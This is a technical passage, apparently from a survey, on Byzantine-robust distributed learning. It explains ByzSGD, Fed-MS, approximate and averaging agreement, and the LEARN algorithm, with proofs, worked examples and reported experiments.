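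A separate calculation limits the time between gathers to

$$T \le \frac{1}{3\eta_1 L}.$$

If the honest models lie within a distance K of one another, gradients at those models differ by at most LK, and the servers' aggregates by at most 3LK. Each step then adds at most $3\eta_1 LK$ to the gap, so the gap takes at least $1/(3\eta_1 L)$ steps to grow by K. This limit is better understood as a rule of thumb, because it leaves out the noise from random batches. Taken literally, it would mean that servers with identical models never separate.

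### What the theorem assumes about the gradients

The theorem guarantees that the true gradient tends to zero at every honest server. It requires the workers' data to be independent samples from one distribution. Hospital branches with different kinds of patients would violate this condition. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* later removed it.

The honest gradients must also not be too noisy. Minimum-diameter averaging needs

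$$\kappa\,\frac{2f_w}{n_w-f_w}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g-\mathbb{E}g\|^2}\;\le\;\|\nabla\ell(\theta)\| \quad\text{for some } \kappa>1,$$

where g is an honest worker's gradient and ℓ is the loss. With 18 workers, the noise can be almost 8.5 times as large as the true gradient if one worker is Byzantine, but only 1.3 times as large if five are. Multi-Krum is far more demanding, with a limit of 0.08 in the latter case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the ratio during the first 100 steps of training. A batch of 32 images was enough for minimum-diameter averaging with one Byzantine worker. With five, even 256 images were too few.

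Larger batches help, but they can't satisfy the condition throughout training, because the true gradient shrinks near a minimum and the noise usually does not. The proof also assumes that the true gradient stays above a positive threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the gradient tends to zero. A more cautious reading is that the models improve until the gradient is about as small as the threshold and then fluctuate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say in discussing their experiments that minimum-diameter averaging only brings training into a region around a local minimum.

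### Fetching one model instead of several

In a synchronous network, ByzSGD can tolerate any minority of Byzantine workers with fewer messages. Each worker fetches a model from a single server, going through the servers in turn from a random starting point. If the model looks suspicious, the worker tries the next server. With ten workers and five servers, an ordinary step now takes 50 uploads and ten downloads. Workers still fetch all the models and take their median after every gather.

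A worker can check the model it fetches because it can roughly predict that model. It gets the prediction, $\hat\theta$, by applying its own gradient to its current model. It then computes a new gradient at the fetched model and applies two filters.

The Lipschitz filter calculates

$$k=\frac{\|g_{\text{new}}-g_{\text{old}}\|}{\|\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|},$$

which estimates how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. The worker compares k with the values from earlier steps and rejects the model if k is above the quantile $(n_s-f_s)/n_s$. With five servers, one of them Byzantine, the cut-off is the 80th percentile. A strange model often has a very different gradient and therefore a large k. But an attacker can look for a model that is far away and still has an ordinary gradient.

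The outliers filter is there to catch such models. It requires the fetched model to lie within the following distance of the prediction:

$$\eta_0\|g_0\|\left(\frac{(3T+2)(n_w-f_w)}{4f_w}+2\big((t-1)\bmod T\big)\right).$$

The factor $\eta_0\|g_0\|$ is the length of a reference gradient step. This filter alone would accept a nearby model that lies in the wrong direction, so the worker needs both filters.

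The distance limit is loose. With 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and T = 333, it starts at about 375 times the length of the reference step and grows to about 1,039 times before the next gather. With one Byzantine worker, it starts at about 4,755 times, so the limit is looser when there are fewer Byzantine workers. A Byzantine server can therefore deviate widely without exceeding the limit, which makes protection depend heavily on the Lipschitz filter.

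The filters come from LiuBei, an earlier synchronous algorithm by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*. LiuBei needs $3f_s+1$ servers, one fewer than ByzSGD, and its servers combine their models by averaging the values closest to the median. The paper reports a measured overhead of about 24% compared with ordinary TensorFlow, and 70% higher throughput than GuanYu, an asynchronous algorithm that needs three message rounds in every step. GuanYu's proof depends on the assumption that the honest servers' models stay within a bounded distance of each other. In June 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues merged the two lines of work into ByzSGD, in which occasional gathers replace both the third round and that assumption.

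### How well did it work?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD on up to 20 workers and six servers, none with graphics processors, and set T to 333. Most experiments trained CifarNet on CIFAR-10. With no attack, ordinary TensorFlow with one server reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds. The slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer, and its final accuracy was about 5% lower.

The 32% figure applies to a model of only 6.7 megabytes. In a wider set of tests that measured updates per second, the overhead was 24% to 176% for the synchronous version and 28% to 220% for the asynchronous one. At 220%, an update takes about 3.2 times as long. The synchronous version was up to 70% faster than the asynchronous one, with the largest gains on large models, where each message saved matters more.

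In tests of ByzSGD, the strongest form of the "a little is enough" attack had a clear effect once more than 20% of the workers were Byzantine. With eight attackers out of 20 workers, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%. The synchronous version nominally tolerates eight, but only if the noise stays below 0.75 times the true gradient, which it did not. Larger batches recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the number of Byzantine workers that ByzSGD can handle in practice depends on the batch size as well as on $n_w$.

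The evidence on Byzantine servers is more limited. One server attacked in four ways: it flipped the sign of its model, set a random 10% of the weights to zero, sent random numbers, or multiplied every weight by 1.035. Training reached a high accuracy each time. But all four attacks follow fixed rules that don't take the filters into account. An attacker who knows the filters' formulas could search for the most harmful model that still passes, or send different models to different workers. The researchers reported no attack by two servers at once and none in which Byzantine servers and workers cooperated. They also ran ten servers with settings for up to three Byzantine ones, but without any attack, and by their own rule three would require 11 servers.

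In the experiments, the filters rejected honest models less than 1% of the time when there was no attack. The sign-flipping attack caused many more rejections, although the wasted bandwidth stayed below 25%. Under the other three attacks, the rejection rate was at most 3.5%. The choice of T involves a similar trade-off between speed and stability. Rare gathers save time, but under the sign-flipping attack they made accuracy fluctuate more towards the end of training. Gathering at every step was slower but gave the steadiest results.

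### Building it in ordinary software

In TensorFlow's standard distributed mode, all machines share one computation graph, which a Byzantine node can use to write to honest machines and run code on them. Aggregation rules can't prevent this. *Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) presents a library that gives each machine its own graph and works with both TensorFlow and PyTorch. Implementing a replicated server takes about a dozen lines of code. The server collects $n_w-f_w$ gradients, aggregates them and updates its model, then collects $n_s-f_s$ models from the other servers and aggregates those to update its model again. In this version, the servers exchange models at every step.

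Guerraoui and colleagues used Garfield to measure the sources of overhead. Tolerating Byzantine servers as well as workers added 53% overhead compared with tolerating Byzantine workers alone. On graphics processors, full Byzantine tolerance added 22% compared with a simple scheme for servers that may crash but otherwise behave correctly. Communication made up over 75% of the overhead and robust aggregation only 11%, so faster aggregation rules would not help much. Byzantine tolerance also reduced accuracy by up to 10%, while crash tolerance alone did not reduce it. The library includes a tool that runs a few training steps and reports how often the noise condition holds for each aggregation rule. Given what happened with eight attacking workers, the condition is worth checking before relying on any of these guarantees.

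### Several servers in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organizations (the clients) train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. *LiD-FL* (2024) describes a trusted server as typical here too. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) relies on the server more heavily, having it train on a small dataset of its own and use the result to filter the clients' updates. This can work even when most clients are malicious, but a Byzantine server could use the same filter to exclude honest clients' updates.

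In *Fed-MS*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024) considered the opposite case, with Byzantine servers and honest clients. They focused on edge networks, where servers often stand outdoors and are easier to attack than machines in a data centre. They describe their work as the first on federated learning with Byzantine servers, although ByzSGD had addressed much the same problem four years earlier.

In each round of Fed-MS, a client takes several training steps on its own data and uploads its model to one randomly chosen server. Each server averages the models it receives and broadcasts the result to all clients. If B of the P servers may be Byzantine, each client takes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean of the models it receives, discarding the B largest and B smallest values in each coordinate. The servers never communicate with one another. They don't need a gather phase because they keep no model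 between rounds, and the clients' trimmed means keep the models from drifting apart.

| | Network | Servers needed if one is Byzantine | Byzantine workers or clients | How a worker gets its model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiuBei | Synchronous | 4 | Under half | Fetches one and filters it |
| ByzSGD | Synchronous | 5 | Under half | Fetches one and filters it |
| ByzSGD | Asynchronous | 5 | Under a third | Median of a quorum |
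| Fed-MS | Synchronous | 3 | None | Trimmed mean of all |

With 50 clients and ten servers, random uploading takes 50 uploads per round instead of 500. Every client still has to receive ten models, which takes little bandwidth only if one wireless broadcast reaches many clients at once. Random uploading also leaves each server with only about five clients' models to average, so even honest servers compute different averages.

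Qi and colleagues proved that the expected error falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is now the number of training rounds. Clients may hold different data, but their losses must be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, which rules out neural networks. One constant in the proof looks too small. The term for Byzantine servers is proportional to P/(P − 2B)², so if a quarter of the servers were Byzantine, their influence would vanish as the total number grew. But however many servers there are, that quarter can still shift a trimmed mean by a fixed share of the spread of the honest servers' values. The faulty step compares a sum over some of the sorted values with the sum over all of them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives P/(P − 2B) instead, which keeps the 1/T rate but makes the constant larger.

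The experiments trained a neural network, MobileNet V2, on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and ten servers. Two of the servers were Byzantine and, depending on the attack, added noise to their models, sent random values, reversed the latest update or sent outdated models. Fed-MS reached 73–76% accuracy after 60 epochs under all four attacks. Ordinary federated averaging stayed between 8% and 20% when the servers sent random values or reversed updates. Accuracy was equally poor under those two attacks when clients trimmed only one value from each end despite there being two Byzantine servers, so a system like this needs a safe estimate of B, the number of Byzantine servers. When the clients' data differed strongly, accuracy under the noise attack was about 8 percentage points lower than with nearly identical data.

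These results depend on every client being honest, because the servers take plain averages. If a single Byzantine client uploaded a corrupt model to all ten servers, it would corrupt every server's average, and the trimmed mean would have no good values to keep. Qi and colleagues leave the case where both clients and servers can be Byzantine to future work.

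## What kind of agreement do peers need?

The proof for ByzSGD assumes that no attacker controls which honest messages arrive late. Peers need a form of agreement that they can reach without this assumption. Their outputs must be close to each other and must also reflect the honest nodes' inputs. Without the second condition, all nodes could output zero and agree perfectly while learning nothing. Researchers first worked out suitable conditions for single numbers, such as clock readings, and then extended them to vectors.

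### Agreeing on a number

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, replaced exact consensus with two conditions:

- Agreement: the honest nodes' outputs lie within ε of each other, where ε can be any positive number chosen in advance.
- Validity: every honest output lies between the smallest and the largest honest input.

Their synchronous algorithm needs n > 3f. In each round, every node sends its value to all the others and collects n values, filling in a default for any that are missing. It discards the f lowest and f highest values, so everything left is within the range of the honest nodes' values. It then selects the smallest remaining value and every f-th value after that, and takes their average as its new value. With f = 1 it selects every remaining value, so the rule is the ordinary trimmed mean.

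Suppose A, B and C are honest and hold 0, 4 and 8. D is Byzantine and sends −100 to A, 4 to B and 100 to C. A has −100, 0, 4 and 8, discards the two extremes and moves to 2, the average of the other two. D then does this again.

| | A | B | C | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| After round 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

If D instead sends −100 to everyone, all three nodes compute 2 and agree after one round. But their average falls from 4 to 2, whereas equivocation left it unchanged.

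The diameter shrinks in every round because two honest nodes' lists differ in at most f entries. Each node keeps only every f-th value, so the first value one node keeps can't exceed the second value another keeps, and so on up the list. The gaps between matching values therefore don't overlap, and together they cover at most the honest range. If each node keeps c values, the nodes' averages differ by at most the honest range divided by c. With ten nodes, f = 1 gives c = 8, and f = 3 gives c = 2. Dolev and colleagues proved that no algorithm of this type can guarantee a larger reduction in one round.

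In the example, ten rounds bring the values within 0.01 of each other. But the nodes don't know the honest range, so each one estimates the number of rounds from all the values it receives at the start. If D first sends −1,000,000, the estimate rises to 27. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang point out in *SoK*, a survey of approximate agreement, that the adversary can therefore choose the running time. A later protocol removed this flaw.

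Approximate agreement is possible in an asynchronous network, where deterministic consensus is not. Nodes wait for n − f values, so two honest lists can differ in 2f entries, and each node keeps only every 2f-th value. This algorithm needs n > 5f. Abraham, Amit and Dolev later reduced the requirement to n > 3f, the best possible.

### Agreeing on a vector

Scalar agreement can be extended to vectors by treating each coordinate separately. The output then stays inside the smallest box that contains the honest vectors, but some vectors in that box may not be valid. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example with four nodes. The three honest nodes hold the probability vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). If the Byzantine node sends (0, 0, 0) and the honest nodes take the trimmed mean of each coordinate, they agree on (1/6,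 1/6, 1/6), which is not a probability vector because its entries add up to 1/2.

Vaidya and Garg therefore require every output to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of those inputs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A weighted average of probability vectors is also a probability vector, so this requirement rules out the bad result.

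A node can't compute the honest hull, since it doesn't know which vectors are honest. But it can find a region that is certain to lie inside:

1. Leave out f of the received vectors, in every possible way.
2. Each time, take the convex hull of the vectors that remain.
3. Keep only the points that lie in all of these hulls.

Mendes and Herlihy, who published the same idea in 2013, called this region the safe area. At least one way of leaving out f vectors removes all the Byzantine ones, so the safe area lies inside the honest hull whichever nodes are Byzantine. For single numbers, the safe area is the range that remains after discarding the f lowest and f highest values. As in the scalar algorithm, nodes repeatedly exchange their vectors and move to a point in the safe area.

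### Why the number of nodes grows with the dimension

The safe area can be empty, as it is when f = 1 and there are three vectors at the corners of a triangle. Leaving out one corner at a time produces the three sides, and no point lies on all three. Adding a fourth vector in the same plane ensures that the safe area is not empty. If the four vectors are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the point where its diagonals cross lies in every hull. Otherwise, one vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and that vector is in every hull.

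In d dimensions, (d + 1)f + 1 vectors always have a non-empty safe area. Vaidya and Garg prove this with Tverberg's theorem, which says that any set of this many vectors can be split into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. Removing any f vectors leaves at least one group intact, so the shared point is still in the convex hull of the remaining vectors.

An asynchronous network needs f more nodes. Suppose A, B and C are at the corners of a triangle and a fourth node, D, has sent nothing. The others can't wait for D, because it may have crashed. But D may also be honest and slow, in which case A has to allow for B or C being Byzantine. Only outputs on the side AC are guaranteed to be valid if B is Byzantine, and only outputs on the side AB if C is. The two sides meet only at A's own position, so A can't move. The same argument applies to B and C, so the three never get closer. Agreement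 in a plane therefore takes five nodes if one may be Byzantine.

Vaidya and Garg proved that an asynchronous network needs more than (d + 2)f nodes, and that this number is enough. A synchronous network needs more than (d + 1)f nodes, and also more than 3f. For a model with a million parameters, an asynchronous network would need 1,000,003 nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node and 10,000,021 to tolerate ten. An asynchronous network of 100 nodes could tolerate one Byzantine node only if the model had at most 97 parameters. If a million nodes each sent a 4-megabyte vector to all the others, one round would generate about four million terabytes of traffic. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) conclude that the safe area is "only of theoretical interest" for their purposes.

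Finding a safe point also takes a lot of computation. Vaidya and Garg use a linear program with separate variables for every way of leaving out f vectors. For 31 nodes, six of them Byzantine, and vectors of only four numbers, the program has about 18 million variables. In *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement*, Dotan, Stern and Zohar (2022) avoid the exponential computation for a variant of the problem where nodes can check whether an input is valid. But a gradient computed on another node's private data is hard to check this way.

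### The hull can be far from the average

Even with enough nodes, the hull condition doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the average honest gradient, which learning needs. Suppose a synchronous network has ten nodes, one of which may be Byzantine, and each node holds a vector of eight numbers. Eight of the vectors are close to a vector u but differ slightly, so that none of the eight is a combination of the others. The other two nodes hold 0.

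If a node leaves out one of the eight vectors, every point in the hull of the remaining vectors has zero weight on that vector. The only point with zero weight on all eight is 0, so the safe area contains only 0. All honest nodes must therefore end up at 0, although eight of the ten nodes started near u. If one of the two nodes holding 0 is Byzantine, the honest average is about 0.89u, while a plain average of all ten vectors would be 0.8u.

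Cambus and Melnyk (2023), in *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols*, measure how serious this is. Any n − f of the vectors might be the honest ones, so Cambus and Melnyk find the smallest ball that contains the average of every such group. They then divide the distance between the output and the true honest average by the ball's radius. In the example, the possible averages run from about 0.78u to 0.89u, and the ratio is 16. They proved that no algorithm that obeys the hull condition can guarantee a ratio below 2d, which is two million for a model with a million parameters.

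### Averaging agreement

In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give up the hull and put a bound on the average instead. Let the honest nodes start with vectors $x_1,\dots,x_h$ and end with $y_1,\dots,y_h$. Write $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages of these vectors and Δ for their diameter. A protocol achieves averaging agreement with constant C if, for every whole number N that it receives as input, all honest starting vectors and every Byzantine attack,

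$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(y)^2 \le \frac{\Delta(x)^2}{4^N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\bar{y}-\bar{x}\|^2 \le C^2\,\Delta(x)^2 .$$

The expectations allow for protocols that use randomness. For a deterministic protocol, the conditions simplify to

$$\Delta(y) \le \frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\bar{y}-\bar{x}\| \le C\,\Delta(x).$$

Either condition is trivial to satisfy on its own. Nodes can reduce the diameter of their outputs to zero by all outputting zero, and they can leave the average unchanged by all keeping their own vectors.

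The first condition controls drift. N sets how closely the nodes must agree, so a learning algorithm can use a larger N when it needs more precision. At step 1,000, El-Mhamdi and colleagues use N = 10 for gradients, which reduces their diameter by a factor of 1,024, but only N = 1 for models. Because the target is a reduction factor and not a fixed distance ε, nodes can tell when to stop without estimating the honest range. D's opening value of −1,000,000 would therefore not add any rounds.

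The second condition limits how far Byzantine nodes can move the average of the honest nodes' vectors. The limit is proportional to the initial diameter because honest nodes can't distinguish Byzantine vectors from honest ones when they lie within the honest vectors' spread. If all honest nodes start with the same vector, the diameter is zero and they must keep that vector. In the scalar example, D moved the average by 2 when the diameter was 8, so C must be at least 1/4 for the trimmed mean with four nodes.

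C must also be the same for every N. Otherwise, Byzantine nodes could push the average further and further as the other nodes moved closer to agreement. A protocol can meet this requirement if the possible shift in each round shrinks along with the diameter. For example, if each round halves the diameter and moves the average by at most a quarter of the diameter at the start of that round, the total shift is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 of the initial diameter.

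Allowing nodes to leave the honest hull removes the obstacle that kept A, B and C from moving. Suppose their triangle has sides of length 1, B is Byzantine, and the slow node D holds the same vector as A. If everyone moves to the centre of the triangle, they leave the honest hull, which is the side AC. But the centre is only a third of the honest vectors' diameter from their average, so averaging agreement permits the move if the averaging constant is at least 1/3. This calculation uses only distances and would be the same in a million dimensions, whereas whether several hulls share a point depends on the dimension. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that averaging agreement is possible whenever n > 3f, so four nodes can tolerate one Byzantine node, whatever the size of the model.

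El-Mhamdi and colleagues call averaging agreement weaker than approximate agreement, but whether it is weaker depends on C. A vector in the honest hull is at most (h − 1)/h times the diameter from the honest average. A protocol that stays in the hull and shrinks the diameter fast enough therefore achieves averaging agreement with C just below 1. It may do no better, since the average in the ten-node example moves by 8/9 of the diameter. Averaging agreement with C = 1/2 rules out such a move, so a small C requires more than staying in the hull.

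### What the nodes lose by leaving the hull

The faulty result (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) satisfies averaging agreement. All honest nodes hold the same vector, so the final diameter is zero. That vector is 0.29 away from the honest average of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the initial diameter was 0.71, so any C of at least 0.41 allows this output.

The trimmed mean keeps every coordinate within the honest range, but it can break a relationship between coordinates. Suppose a model's designers want two weights to stay equal, so the honest gradients have equal entries for them, say (0, 0), (4, 4) and (8, 8). If a Byzantine node sends (−100, 100), the trimmed mean is (2, 6), and the update makes the weights unequal.

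With minimum-diameter averaging, a single coordinate can also fall outside the range of the honest values. If the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 1 and the Byzantine value is −0.9, the group of four with the smallest diameter is 0, 0, 0 and −0.9. Its average is −0.225, although no honest value is negative. If these values are gradients, the model moves in a direction that none of the honest gradients would move it.

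Cambus and Melnyk propose a compromise that requires outputs to stay in the box but not necessarily in the hull. Their algorithm works for n > 3f and reduces the ratio from at least 2d to at most 2√d in a synchronous network. For a million parameters, the ratio falls from at least two million to at most 2,000. The compromise would still allow (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which lies in the box.

Leaving the honest hull matters most when the output must satisfy a constraint, such as being a probability vector or a meeting point that keeps robots inside a safe area. If the constraint is known and the permitted vectors form a convex set, each node can replace its output with the nearest permitted vector. This never increases the distance between two outputs, or between an output and the honest average. However, it doesn't preserve properties that the honest vectors share but nobody has specified as constraints.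 For example, if moving the model in a certain direction would raise every honest node's loss, a gradient step can move it that way only if the gradient lies outside the honest hull.

The convex hull offers less protection when peers combine whole models instead of gradients. For a convex loss, any weighted average of good models is also a good model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, so a network can lie in the hull of several good ones and still perform badly.

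## Why is collaborative learning equivalent to averaging agreement?

Averaging agreement is a problem about vectors and involves no data or training. El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduced it because it contains the main difficulty of learning among peers who can't trust one another. They proved that a protocol for averaging agreement can serve as the core of a learning algorithm, and that a learning algorithm can solve averaging agreement. The constant C stays practically the same in both directions.

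### The learning problem

Each honest peer j has its own loss $\ell_j(\theta)$, the average error of a model θ on that peer's data. The mean of the honest peers' losses is $\bar\ell$. When training ends, each holds its own model. Write $\bar\theta$ for the average of these models and Δ(θ) for their diameter. An algorithm solves C-collaborative learning if, for every δ > 0 and every Byzantine attack,

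$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\theta)^2 \le \delta^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\bar\ell(\bar\theta)\|^2 \le (1+\delta)^2C^2K^2 .$$

As before, K is the largest gap between two honest peers' true gradients. The first condition limits drift, and the second requires the average model to reach a point where the average loss is nearly flat. With C = 1/2, K = 2 and δ = 0.1, the gradient there may still have a length of about 1.1. Longer training reduces δ but not CK.

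The peers' losses and data must satisfy four assumptions:

- No loss is ever negative.
- The losses are smooth, with smoothness constant L.
- The gradient from a single data point has a variance of at most σ², and peers draw their data points independently. A batch of b points reduces the variance to σ²/b.
- The peers know a bound $\ell_{\max}$ on their losses at the starting model. In image classification, such a bound usually exists because pixel values are bounded.

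These are weaker than the assumptions behind ByzSGD, which rule out differing data, attacker-controlled delays and very noisy gradients.

The definition of K is restrictive because it covers all possible parameters, including ones that training never reaches. If one peer has the loss ½θ² and another has θ², their gradients are θ and 2θ. The gap between these gradients grows without limit as θ grows, so K is infinite and the guarantee is meaningless. The guarantee is useful only if the gap between peers' gradients is bounded across all parameters.

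Peers with very different data may not want a common model at all. The definition can accommodate them. Suppose peer j wants a personal model x with a low loss $f_j(x)$, but pays a penalty for moving away from the common model θ. Its loss is then

$$\ell_j(\theta)=\min_x\Big(f_j(x)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x-\theta\|^2\Big),$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The peers only have to agree on θ.

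### The LEARN algorithm

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call their algorithm LEARN. It can use any protocol for averaging agreement, whose input N is the number of times the diameter must halve. Each honest peer does the following:

1. Generate the starting model from a common seed.
2. Set the learning rate to η = δ/(12L) and calculate the number of iterations, T.
3. In iteration t, compute a gradient $g_t$ at its own current model, on a batch of its own data.
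4. Run averaging agreement on the gradients with N = ⌈log₂ t⌉, and call the result $\gamma_t$.
5. Take the step $\theta_{t+1/2}=\theta_t-\eta\gamma_t$.
6. Run averaging agreement on the models $\theta_{t+1/2}$ with N = 1. The result is the next model, $\theta_{t+1}$.
7. After T iterations, pick one iteration at random with the common seed and return the model from that iteration.

Peers communicate only during the two agreements, so Byzantine peers can't interfere anywhere else.

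The agreement on gradients prevents Byzantine peers from pushing the average update by more than C times the diameter of the honest gradients. It also stops honest peers from each following their own data. Since $2^N$ is at least t, the updates of two honest peers in iteration t differ by at most 1/t of the gradients' diameter.

These remaining differences would still add up. If the gradients' diameter stayed at K, two models could separate by ηK(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). This sum grows slowly but without limit, reaching 7.5ηK after 1,000 iterations and 14.4ηK after a million. In practice the models could separate faster, because their gradients differ more once the models do. Agreement on the models prevents this build-up by halving their diameter after every step. One halving per step is enough because each step adds less than the one before, and the models' diameter shrinks roughly as ηK/t.

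### Following the average model

The proof tracks the average model $\bar\theta_t$, which no peer ever computes. Its effective gradient is the gradient that would explain its movement in one full iteration:

$$\bar G_t=\frac{\bar\theta_t-\bar\theta_{t+1}}{\eta}.$$

The average model therefore performs ordinary gradient descent, but with $\bar G_t$ in place of the true gradient $\nabla\bar\ell(\bar\theta_t)$. The error $e_t$ is the difference between the two, and it has four sources:

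- Peers compute gradients at their own models instead of at the average model. This contributes at most LΔ(θ).
- Random batches add noise, which larger batches reduce.
- The agreement on gradients can shift their average by C times their diameter. Once the models are close and the batches large, that diameter is at most about K.
- The agreement on models can shift the average model by C times the models' diameter. Dividing by η turns this into an error in the gradient, which shrinks as 1/t.

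The first and last errors fade as the models converge, and the peers can make the second as small as they need by using larger batches. This leaves only the shift of up to CK caused by the agreement on gradients.

Smoothness then gives a bound on the average loss after each iteration:

$$\bar\ell(\bar\theta_{t+1})\le\bar\ell(\bar\theta_t)-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{6}\Big)\|\nabla\bar\ell(\bar\theta_t)\|^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(1+\frac{\delta}{6}\Big)\|e_t\|^2 .$$

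The loss must fall whenever the true gradient is clearly longer than the error. The learning rate is proportional to δ because this brings the two brackets close to 1. A larger rate would make the final bound a bigger multiple of CK.

The average loss starts at no more than $\ell_{\max}$ and can't go below zero, so its total fall is at most $\ell_{\max}$. Adding up the bound over all iterations gives

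$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\bar\ell(\bar\theta_t)\|^2\le\frac{4\,\ell_{\max}}{\eta T}+\frac{1+\delta/6}{1-\delta/6}\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2 .$$

As T grows, the first term on the right vanishes and the second approaches C²K² times a factor close to 1. The left side is the average over all iterations, which equals the expected value at an iteration picked at random, so LEARN returns a random iterate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that returning the last model may be more efficient in practice.

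The last step of the proof requires the attack to be independent of which iteration is randomly chosen. But the seed is fixed in advance, so an adversary who knows it also knows which iteration will count. It could behave well until then and concentrate its attack on that iteration. The peers could avoid this by jointly choosing the iteration at random after training.

### What does the guarantee cost?

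LEARN needs on the order of δ⁻³ iterations. The temporary errors take about δ⁻² iterations to become small, and the run must be about 1/δ times as long as that so that these early iterations make up only a small share of the average.

The batches must also grow. A peer can use t data points in iteration t until the batch size reaches the order of δ⁻², then keep it there. Small batches are accurate enough early on, when even a rough estimate points in a useful direction, but not near the end, when the true gradient is small. Halving δ therefore takes about eight times as many iterations with batches four times as large, or about 32 times as many single-point gradient computations.

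The constants are large too. For δ = 0.1, the formulas in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' proof require at least 11 million iterations, whatever the loss. The theorem shows that peers can reach this accuracy, but it's not a practical guide to how long they should train. In their experiments, El-Mhamdi and colleagues kept the batch size at 100.

To calculate T, the peers need values for L, K, C, σ and $\ell_{\max}$. The paper remarks that upper bounds are sufficient and only make training longer. This is not quite right for K, because part of the formula for T contains 1/K². Peers who overestimate K get a weaker guarantee, based on their estimate, and may stop too early to reach (1 + δ)CK for the true K.

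LEARN also needs more communication as training continues, because the gradient agreement has to become more precise. Over 1,000 iterations, it has to halve the gradients' diameter 8,977 times and the models' diameter 1,000 times. Each halving takes at least one round in which every peer sends a full-size vector to all the others, unless the protocol can more than halve the diameter in a single round. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) lists this work among the methods that depend on dense networks and whose traffic grows with the square of the number of peers.

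Cambus and colleagues used the same schedule in their experiments, with log t rounds of exchange in iteration t. This matches LEARN's precision only if every round at least halves the diameter, but some protocols need several rounds to halve it.

### From learning back to agreement

The converse is much easier to prove. Suppose somebody has an algorithm for C-collaborative learning, and the honest nodes want to use it for averaging agreement on their vectors $x_1,\dots,x_h$. Each node j makes up a loss that measures the squared distance to its own vector:

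$$\ell_j(\theta)=\tfrac12\|\theta-x_j\|^2,\qquad \nabla\ell_j(\theta)=\theta-x_j .$$

(Leaving out the ½ doubles both the gradients and K, so the result is the same.) The nodes then train a "model" on these losses and output what they learn.

This works because the quantities in the two problems coincide. The gradients of nodes j and k always differ by exactly $x_j-x_k$ in one direction or the other, so K is the diameter of the inputs, Δ(x). The gradient of the average loss is $\bar\theta-\bar x$, so its length is the distance between the average output and the average input. The guarantee for learning becomes

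$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar\theta-\bar x\|^2\le(1+\delta)^2C^2\Delta(x)^2,$$

which is the averaging condition with constant (1 + δ)C. The nodes also need the diameter of their outputs to be at most $\Delta(x)/2^N$, which they get by running the learning algorithm with a δ no larger than that.

*Collaborative Learning as an Agreement Problem* (Farhadkhani, 2022) gives an example of averaging agreement that also works as a learning problem. Honest nodes A, B and C hold (0, 1, 3), (2, 3, 3) and (7, 2, 6), while a Byzantine node, D, sends (1, 6, 5). The honest average is (3, 2, 4), which also minimizes the average honest loss. The inputs of A and C are furthest apart, so K = Δ(x) = √59 ≈ 7.68.

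Suppose the honest nodes end with (2, 2, 3), (2, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 4). The diameter has fallen to √2, about 1.41. This is less than a quarter of 7.68, so the outputs satisfy the agreement condition for N = 2. Their average is (2, 2.67, 3.33). Subtracting the honest average leaves (−1, 0.67, −0.67), a vector of length 1.37. This length is both the distance the average has moved and the size of the gradient that remains after learning. It is about 0.18 times K, so these outputs are acceptable in either problem for any C of at least 0.18.

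The example also shows how closely related the two problems are when the learning algorithm is LEARN itself. If training starts from θ = 0, A's first gradient is (0, −1, −3), its input with the sign reversed. The same is true of B and C, so agreeing on the first gradients is the original problem with the signs reversed.

The proof of the converse isn't careful enough about how the nodes choose δ. They must know Δ(x), or a positive lower bound on it, but they can't measure Δ(x) reliably because they don't know which vectors are honest. The construction is therefore incomplete as a practical protocol. This matters less for impossibility proofs, which compare only a few fixed sets of inputs. A single small δ should cover all of them, provided one replaces identical inputs with slightly different ones.

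### What follows for learning

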